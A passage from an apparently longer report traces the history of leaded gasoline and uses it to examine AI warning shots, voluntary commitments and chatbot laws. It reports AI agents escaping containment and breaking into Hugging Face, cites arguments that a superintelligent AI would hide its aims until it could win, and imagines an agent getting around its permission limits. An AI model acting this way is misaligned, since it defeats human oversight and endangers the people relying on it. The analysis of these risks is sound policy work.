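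Kehoe argued that everyone has always absorbed some lead, that the body gets rid of it, that it does no harm below a certain level, and that the public was far below that level. He set out the evidence in a memorandum for the US Public Health Service's 1959 review. An ordinary American swallowed about a third of a milligram of lead a day and absorbed somewhat less than a tenth of it. Kehoe's laboratory analyzed duplicates of everything two healthy people ate and drank for about a year each, and compared the lead in the duplicates with the lead in the people's urine and feces. They excreted about 0.02 milligrams a day more than they had swallowed. The extra lead must have come from the air, and Kehoe considered it trivial. He inferred that people in ordinary surroundings excrete as much lead as they take in.

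He then looked for the point at which lead became dangerous. Some volunteers ate added lead for years, and others sat in a chamber of lead dust for seven and a half hours a day, five days a week. None fell ill. He concluded from these experiments and from observing lead workers that people were safe while their blood held less than about 70 micrograms of lead per deciliter (µg/dL), and that poisoning became a risk above 80.

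Kehoe's own figures do not support all of this. If food contributed at most 0.033 milligrams of absorbed lead a day and air 0.02, then air supplied more than a third of the total, though some of the lead in air came from coal smoke and other sources. The volunteers who ate extra lead did not reach a balance. Lead kept building up in them without slowing, in one experiment for four years. Kehoe conceded that a dose harmless for three or four years would probably injure people over ten or more, and that the chamber tests did not match the public's round-the-clock exposure.

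Kehoe's comparison groups were also badly chosen. Herbert Needleman, a researcher on childhood lead poisoning and one of the industry's main opponents, points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998) that one "unexposed" group worked in the Dayton tetraethyl lead plant. Another, in a Mexican village, ate from pottery containing lead, which Kehoe had detected and dismissed. He took the lead in these people's bodies as proof that lead was a normal part of the body, when it showed only that contamination was common.

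### The review of 1959

In November 1958 Ethyl asked Surgeon General Leroy Burney about raising the limit on TEL from three to four cc a gallon. The Public Health Service had no more legal power over TEL than it had in 1925, but a committee of six met in January to advise Burney. Kehoe attended the first day as Ethyl's consultant.

The members reported that, because they lacked medical data, "a conclusive answer is impossible at the present time". They called it regrettable that nobody had done the studies urged in 1926, which would have let them compare the lead in people's bodies then and now. They noted that some authorities believed "we are now close to the tolerable limits of lead absorption".

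They approved the increase anyway, reasoning that the available data did not show a significant added hazard. They required that the national average rise by no more than 0.25 cc a year and not exceed 3.2 cc after five years. Ethyl itself forecast rises of a little over 0.2 cc a year, to 3.07 cc in 1963, so the conditions allowed nearly everything the company had planned. As in 1926, the lack of evidence favored the product, and this time the evidence was missing largely because nobody had acted on the earlier committee's advice.

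The members also asked the Service to study lead in city air and in people, in collaboration with the manufacturers. A joint survey of Cincinnati, Los Angeles and Philadelphia followed in 1961 and 1962. DuPont and Ethyl each supplied one of the four authors of its summary, Ludwig, Diggs and colleagues' *Survey of Lead in the Atmosphere of Three Urban Communities* (1965). The average concentration was 1.4 micrograms of lead per cubic meter of air in Cincinnati, 1.6 in Philadelphia and 2.5 in Los Angeles, and in heavy traffic it ranged from 14 to 44. (Kovarik's online text has "1.4 to 25 mg/m3", which must be a misprint. Twenty-five milligrams would be 125 times the limit for air in lead factories.)

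The industry found these results reassuring. *Antiknock Compounds and Public Health* (1965), a question-and-answer sheet that defended TEL, compared the city averages with the factory limit of 200 micrograms. It acknowledged that the limit assumed a 40-hour week and did not directly apply to people who breathed city air all day and night.

### Patterson and the hearings of 1966

The survey had found blood lead within "normal" limits in almost everyone, and the exceptions were a few people who worked with lead. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, attacked the use of the word "normal". He had been trying to date the earth from the lead that uranium leaves behind as it decays, but lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals to keep it out, and realized that other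 researchers had been measuring their own contamination.

In a 1965 paper, Patterson distinguished the typical amount of lead in modern people from the natural amount. He estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. He put the lead in preindustrial air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic meter, about one two-thousandth of the level in cities. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper before publication, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended printing it so that others could refute it.

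Kehoe and Patterson both testified in June 1966 at Senator Edmund Muskie's hearings on air pollution. Kehoe said there was no evidence of danger. When Muskie asked whether he was certain, Kehoe answered that he had more experience in the field than "anyone else alive". He also testified that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the war despite the growth in traffic. According to Needleman, the earlier samples came more often from industrial sites, which may explain the fall. Patterson cited national monitoring data that showed a rise in the same city. He said city residents had about 50 percent more lead in their blood than people living elsewhere, and argued that harm increases gradually with exposure rather than beginning at a threshold. The Surgeon General, William Stewart, warned that small doses might injure children and pregnant women.

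Patterson had shown that the contamination was enormous, but he had only inferred that it was making people ill. In the 1970s, Needleman found evidence of harm to apparently healthy children. Blood mainly shows recent exposure, so he and his colleagues collected baby teeth, which keep a longer record, from about 2,500 schoolchildren. After they allowed for social class and other differences, children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance. In 1982, a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating the data, and a second inquiry began in 1991 at the suggestion of a law firm that represented Ethyl. Both inquiries cleared him, according to Kovarik, and researchers in other countries found similar results.

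### What took the lead out

The first large step against leaded gasoline came from limits on other pollutants and had little to do with lead poisoning. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel by 90 percent. General Motors, which had sold its half of Ethyl in 1962, planned to do this with catalytic converters, which use platinum to break down exhaust gases. Lead ruins the platinum. The industry had known this for years, and Ethyl had given the 1959 committee a memorandum on how TEL affected converters.

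The act allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions endangered health or if it damaged pollution controls. To protect catalytic converters, the agency required larger filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline from July 1974. New cars with converters could use only unleaded gasoline, so the market for lead would shrink as old cars wore out.

The EPA also limited lead in the gasoline that older cars burned, to protect health. The average gallon contained about 2.2 grams of lead in 1973. That November, the EPA (1973) ordered refiners to cut the average across all grades to 1.7 grams by July 1975 and 0.6 by July 1978. Ethyl and DuPont sued, and the dispute over proof from the 1925 conference resumed in court. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), a D.C. Circuit panel sided with the companies. It held that the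 agency must first show that lead from cars added measurably to the lead in people's bodies, and that this addition caused a significant health hazard to a large part of the public.

The full court reversed the panel in March 1976. Congress had allowed action against emissions that "will endanger" health, and the D.C. Circuit (1976) accepted the agency's view that "a significant risk of harm" was enough. It reasoned that regulation under a precautionary law should come before the harm and ideally prevent it. Judges could now settle the burden of proof because Congress had passed a statute for them to interpret.

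Nriagu quotes a 1975 defense of lead by J. F. Cole, who argued that nobody can prove a substance absolutely safe, and that ignorance justifies more research but not strict limits. The first claim is true, but the industry had paid for nearly all the research for 40 years, so it greatly influenced how long the ignorance lasted.

The phase-down nearly stopped in 1982, when the Reagan administration planned to relax or abolish the limits. The head of the EPA told a visiting refiner that she would not enforce them. After the newspapers found out, the agency tightened the rules instead. Joel Schwartz, an EPA economist whose superiors had asked him to study the effect on small refiners, also looked at health. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in gasoline had fallen by 50 percent and the lead in Americans' blood by 37 percent.

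Leaded fuel still made up about 40 percent of gasoline sales in 1985. That March the EPA (1985) cut the limit from 1.10 grams per leaded gallon to 0.10, effective in January 1986, and gave children's health as a main reason. Converters had created the supply of unleaded gasoline and a growing number of cars that needed it, and the evidence on blood lead persuaded the agency to remove most of the remaining lead. A statutory ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect on January 1, 1996, and the EPA (1996) described it as the end of a 25-year effort. Aircraft, racing cars, boats and farm machines could still use leaded fuel.

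### Blood lead and the total harm

American children under six had an average of about 15 or 16 µg/dL of lead in their blood in the late 1970s and 3.6 by the 1990s. Kitman reports that the share of young children with at least 10 µg/dL fell from 88 percent in 1978 to 9 percent in 1991, by which time federal health officials had made 10 µg/dL their level of concern. Before the phase-out of leaded gasoline, the typical American child had more lead than officials would later accept, but only a fraction of what Kehoe considered safe. Manufacturers were also taking lead out of paint and food cans in these years, so the phase-out does not account for the whole decline.

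Estimates of the total harm are rougher. Kitman cites a 1985 EPA study that estimated up to 5,000 deaths a year from lead-related heart disease before the phase-out. He calculates from a 1988 federal report that about 68 million young children had toxic exposures to lead from gasoline between 1927 and 1987. *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (2022), by Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben, estimates that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 each. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the paper infers earlier exposure from the amount of leaded gasoline in use, and its total includes the effects of lead from other sources such as paint.

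## The case in arguments about AI incidents and regulation

### Who cites leaded gasoline, and for what

Writers on AI usually cite leaded gasoline for the scale of the harm it did. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, will kill everyone on Earth if anyone builds it with present methods. Its twelfth chapter opens with Thomas Midgley and "one of the most pointless engineering disasters in all human history". The book puts the loss for children who grew up near the traffic at an estimated 7.4 IQ points, depending on the dose. It also cites a meta-analysis that attributes 7 to 28 percent of the late-twentieth-century fall in American homicides to the removal of lead. The IQ figure is nearly three times the 2.6-point average that McFarland, Hauer and Reuben calculated for the whole population, so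 it probably describes heavily exposed children.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to explain why companies would go on building something so dangerous. They argue that companies have done it before, despite early warnings and for small gains. They mention that New Jersey briefly banned production and that industry propaganda got the ban lifted, but they leave out the Bayway deaths, the conference and the voluntary rules. They also leave out the Surgeon General's committee, which is a significant omission because propaganda is easier to discount than the findings of independent experts. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, from the University of Texas, endorses the chapter's general point about money and optimism but takes no position on whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

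Andrew Miller (2024), in *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I.*, compares possible AI harms to those of mustard gas, which was only a weapon; dynamite, a tool that armies and assassins also wanted; and leaded gasoline, a useful product that did wide damage because its makers ignored critics such as Alice Hamilton. His AI examples of the third type include Amazon's hiring software, which was biased against women, and a chatbot companion that draws lonely people further into isolation. Miller also claims that General Motors suppressed ethanol, a safe alternative, because the company could not patent it. That is too simple, since ethanol would have had to make up a large share of every gallon.

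Miller credits John Wentworth with making the comparison before him. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth argues that people improve most technologies by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again, so AI is most likely to kill us where this process fails. Leaded gasoline fits his argument because engineers could hear within minutes whether an additive had stopped the knock, but it took half a century to find out what the exhaust did to children.

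Other writers use the case to illustrate diffuse harm or corporate motives. Greg Wilson, in *Regulation Works*, compares the mental harm from social media to pollution. He points out that no single tank of leaded gasoline measurably injured anyone, and that the industry manufactured doubt about the total harm. Lauren Weinstein (2026), in *AI and Gasoline*, accuses technology companies of putting profit before people, as the makers of TEL did. Weinstein notes that TEL harmed workers and researchers from the start, but draws no conclusion from this about regulation.

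None of these writers uses the sequence of events from the deaths in 1924 to the return of sales in 1926. That sequence is most directly relevant to a separate dispute about warning shots.

### The dispute over warning shots

People hope for a warning shot because legislators find it easier to respond to a failure that has already happened than to restrict a profitable technology because of a forecast. Early writers on AI risk often expected no such failure, because they thought an AI clever enough to be dangerous would hide its aims until it could win. More hopeful writers reply that companies now release models in many small steps, and that a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another, so one might try something alarming and fail. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that they have not settled, including what will happen before the first superhuman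 AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this hope in an online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), which does not mention leaded gasoline. They doubt that a clear warning will come, and expect people to misread one if it does. They argue that a superintelligence would not fail clumsily and leave time to shut it down, so any disaster that humanity survives will probably come from a weaker system. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping with a bioweapon, for example, AI companies could use the disaster to argue for more capable AI. They could say that the real danger is bad people, so they must hurry to build AI for pandemic defense, or that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

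Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID as their main historical example. Experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and many thought a leak might have started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares write that this research nevertheless continued "largely unfettered" in August 2025, though they add in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. COVID is an imperfect test because nobody has established where the virus came from, whereas the cause of the Bayway deaths was clear within days.

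They accept that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials were ready to use it. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

An incident in 2026 shows how easily people can dismiss a warning. AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, through a flaw they found themselves. *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria, Everyone Else Loses* (The Daily Wire, 2026), an opinion piece, called this impressive and concerning but very different from an attack on a power plant, because most critical infrastructure has no physical connection to the internet. That argument is too reassuring. In 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline stopped delivering fuel across the southeastern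 United States after an attack on its billing systems, even though the criminals never reached the pipeline's controls. The isolation of power plants also doesn't explain why the agents escaped.

### An accident that pointed to the wrong hazard

Bayway is better evidence than COVID that a disaster can direct attention to the wrong danger. In the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?*, Tim Harford points out that safer working practices could solve the problem in the factories but not the problem of exhaust in city streets.

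The same could happen with AI. Suppose an AI agent with access to a hospital's computers shuts down equipment by mistake and patients die. Investigators would probably recommend narrower permissions, backup systems and human approval for dangerous commands. These measures would be worth having, but they would not show whether a more capable system would respect such limits once it could get around them. If several years then passed without another accident, people might take this as evidence that more capable systems were safe. The committee's 1926 finding that drivers and garage workers were healthy gave similar reassurance, although its study could not have detected slow poisoning.

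Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA, which traced the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 to its probable causes and later landed on the moon in six of seven attempts. They argue that AI companies cannot diagnose why a model misbehaves and can only retrain it until the behavior becomes rare. But diagnosing a problem is not enough if the diagnosis concerns the lesser hazard, as it did at Bayway.

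The history also complicates the claim that a warning shot works if people are prepared for it. In 1924 Henderson and New York City's health board were already worried about exhaust, but they had no federal regulator, legal standard of proof or public research money. An accident can make the public care about a hazard, but it cannot provide any of these. Preparing for an AI incident would therefore mean drafting a law and choosing an agency to enforce it, as well as explaining the risk.

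### Speed, visibility and reversal

The TEL in gasoline in 1976 was the same compound Midgley had tested in 1921, so research on children applied directly to the product on sale. AI companies replace their models within months, so a careful five-year study would describe a model that few people still used. A long trial in a few cities would have suited leaded gasoline but would work badly for AI. But frequent releases also give regulators more chances to intervene. A government could require approval for each new model, whereas leaded gasoline went more than 30 years between its first and second federal reviews.

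The harm from lead was also hard to see. Henderson predicted in 1925 that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognized the danger. Needleman and Gee recall this prediction in the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, and count 50 to 70 years between the warning and the phase-out in America and Europe. The slow harms that worry Wilson and Miller closely resemble this case, but extinction by a superintelligence would not. Better measurement would have exposed the damage from lead at any time after the 1920s because it was already happening, but nobody can measure the damage from a machine that hasn't been built. Tests on weaker models may give some indication of how such a machine would behave.

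People could also reverse the decision of 1926, though too late for the children it had already harmed. Yudkowsky and Soares write of artificial superintelligence (ASI), "With ASI, there is no second time." If they are right, waiting is more dangerous than the history of leaded gasoline suggests, because people eventually corrected that mistake. For readers who doubt that AI could escape human control, half a century of avoidable damage is probably a more useful example of what could go wrong.

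The two industries also talk about danger differently. Kehoe spent four decades denying that leaded gasoline endangered the public. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Nicolas Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts tobacco companies, which kept asking for more research, with AI companies, which talk constantly about potential future risks. Kayser-Bril considers this talk a business strategy, and it may be one, but critics of AI do not have to spend decades getting the industry to admit that a serious hazard is possible. Still, the admission places little burden on a company unless a law attaches duties to it.

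### Deaths that did bring lasting law

Some fatal disasters have led to laws that lasted:

| Disaster | Deaths | Law that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler explosion on the steamboat Moselle, April 1838 | About 150 | Steamboat Act, July 1838 |
| Fire on the steamboat Henry Clay, July 1852 | At least 70 | Steamboat Act, August 1852 |
| Boiler explosion on the steamboat Sultana, April 1865 | About 1,700 | Steamboat inspection act, 1871 |
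| Elixir Sulfanilamide, fall of 1937 | More than 100 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 |
| London smog, December 1952 | At least 4,000 | Clean Air Act, 1956 |

Congress needed three attempts to regulate steamboats. The 1838 act required inspections but did not define a safe boiler, and it let local judges choose the inspectors. The 1852 act set standards for boilers, required pressure tests, and introduced licenses for pilots and engineers. Local officials enforced it unevenly, and the Sultana sailed badly overloaded and with a poorly repaired boiler. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service, whose duties the Coast Guard still performs.

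The 1937 poisonings led to a new law faster. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the drug only because the label called it an "elixir," which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A bill to strengthen the drug law had been before Congress since 1933. It passed in 1938 with a new requirement that manufacturers show a drug to be safe before selling it. In 1925, Haven Emerson had asked for a similar rule for dangerous chemicals, but the new law did not cover gasoline.

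Wilson gives thalidomide as another example. The sedative caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children, but the United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for more data. Congress still passed a law in 1962 requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. A country can therefore learn from a disaster that happens mostly elsewhere. This is encouraging for AI because companies sell the same models around the world.

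Bayway had fewer deaths than any of these disasters, and the victims were workers rather than customers or passengers. But the lower death toll may not be the main explanation. The steamboat laws dealt with boilers, which had killed passengers, and the 1938 law dealt with untested drugs, one of which had killed patients. In both drug cases, an agency already had some authority and a bill was already before Congress, whereas Hugh Cumming had neither in 1925.

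Neither Bayway nor these other examples can show how often disasters lead to lasting law. Bayway is well known because leaded gasoline went on to poison so many people. If Congress had banned the fuel in 1926, few people would now remember the five deaths. Suppose there have been 100 comparable disasters. Whether ten or 90 of them led to lasting law, a writer could find at least ten examples of either outcome, so one example tells us almost nothing about the rate. To estimate it, researchers would need to list disasters regardless of outcome and count how many were followed by lasting law. They would also need to compare the industries involved with similar ones that had no disaster, since some laws would have passed anyway.

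Bayway does refute the stronger claim that deaths, front-page coverage and emergency bans always produce lasting regulation.

The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) raises a related objection to the book's choice of history. Many predicted catastrophes never happened, from Malthus's famines to the Y2K computer bug, and Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. Y2K is a poor example because programmers spent years fixing the code, but the objection is fair. A list of ignored warnings that came true cannot show how often ignored warnings come true.

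### Voluntary commitments in 2026

American AI policy in late 2026 partly resembles the arrangement of 1926. This comparison is inferred from the terms of the agreements, and neither the companies nor the press reports make it. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), in *What's In A Name?*, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have standards to apply.

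Ethyl's promise to follow the 1926 rules apparently removed the pressure for state laws, and the accord could do the same for AI. Unlike the 1926 rules, though, the accord includes outside auditors and a deadline.

Outside evaluators of AI also have more freedom than the Bureau of Mines had after Ethyl gained the power to veto its reports. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI said it allows four outside groups to publish independently, though it can redact confidential information and request delays.

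Even narrow redactions can keep readers from fully checking a report's conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

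AI companies also face some binding law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It passed a year after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and before any catastrophe of the kind it is meant to prevent. So regulation can come without a warning shot, although this law mostly requires disclosure and does not make companies prove that a model is safe.

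### Chatbot laws after the deaths of minors

Deaths have already led to laws on companion chatbots. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October and later supported California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A similar law in New York took effect in November 2025.

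As at Bayway, the known deaths were few. But the victims were children using an ordinary consumer product, and their families' lawsuits made some of the conversations public. Lawmakers were also responding to the same use of the product that had preceded the deaths, so the remedy was much more closely linked to the hazard than in 1924.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other dangers. It would have put more of the burden of proof on companies than SB 243, which lets them keep offering the chatbots if they follow its rules.

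SB 243 deals mainly with acute danger. Apart from the reminders to take a break, it does little about the slow isolation of lonely users that Miller described a year earlier. From July 2027, operators must report annually how often they referred users to crisis services, but those figures will not show whether years of talking to a chatbot leave a child with fewer friends.
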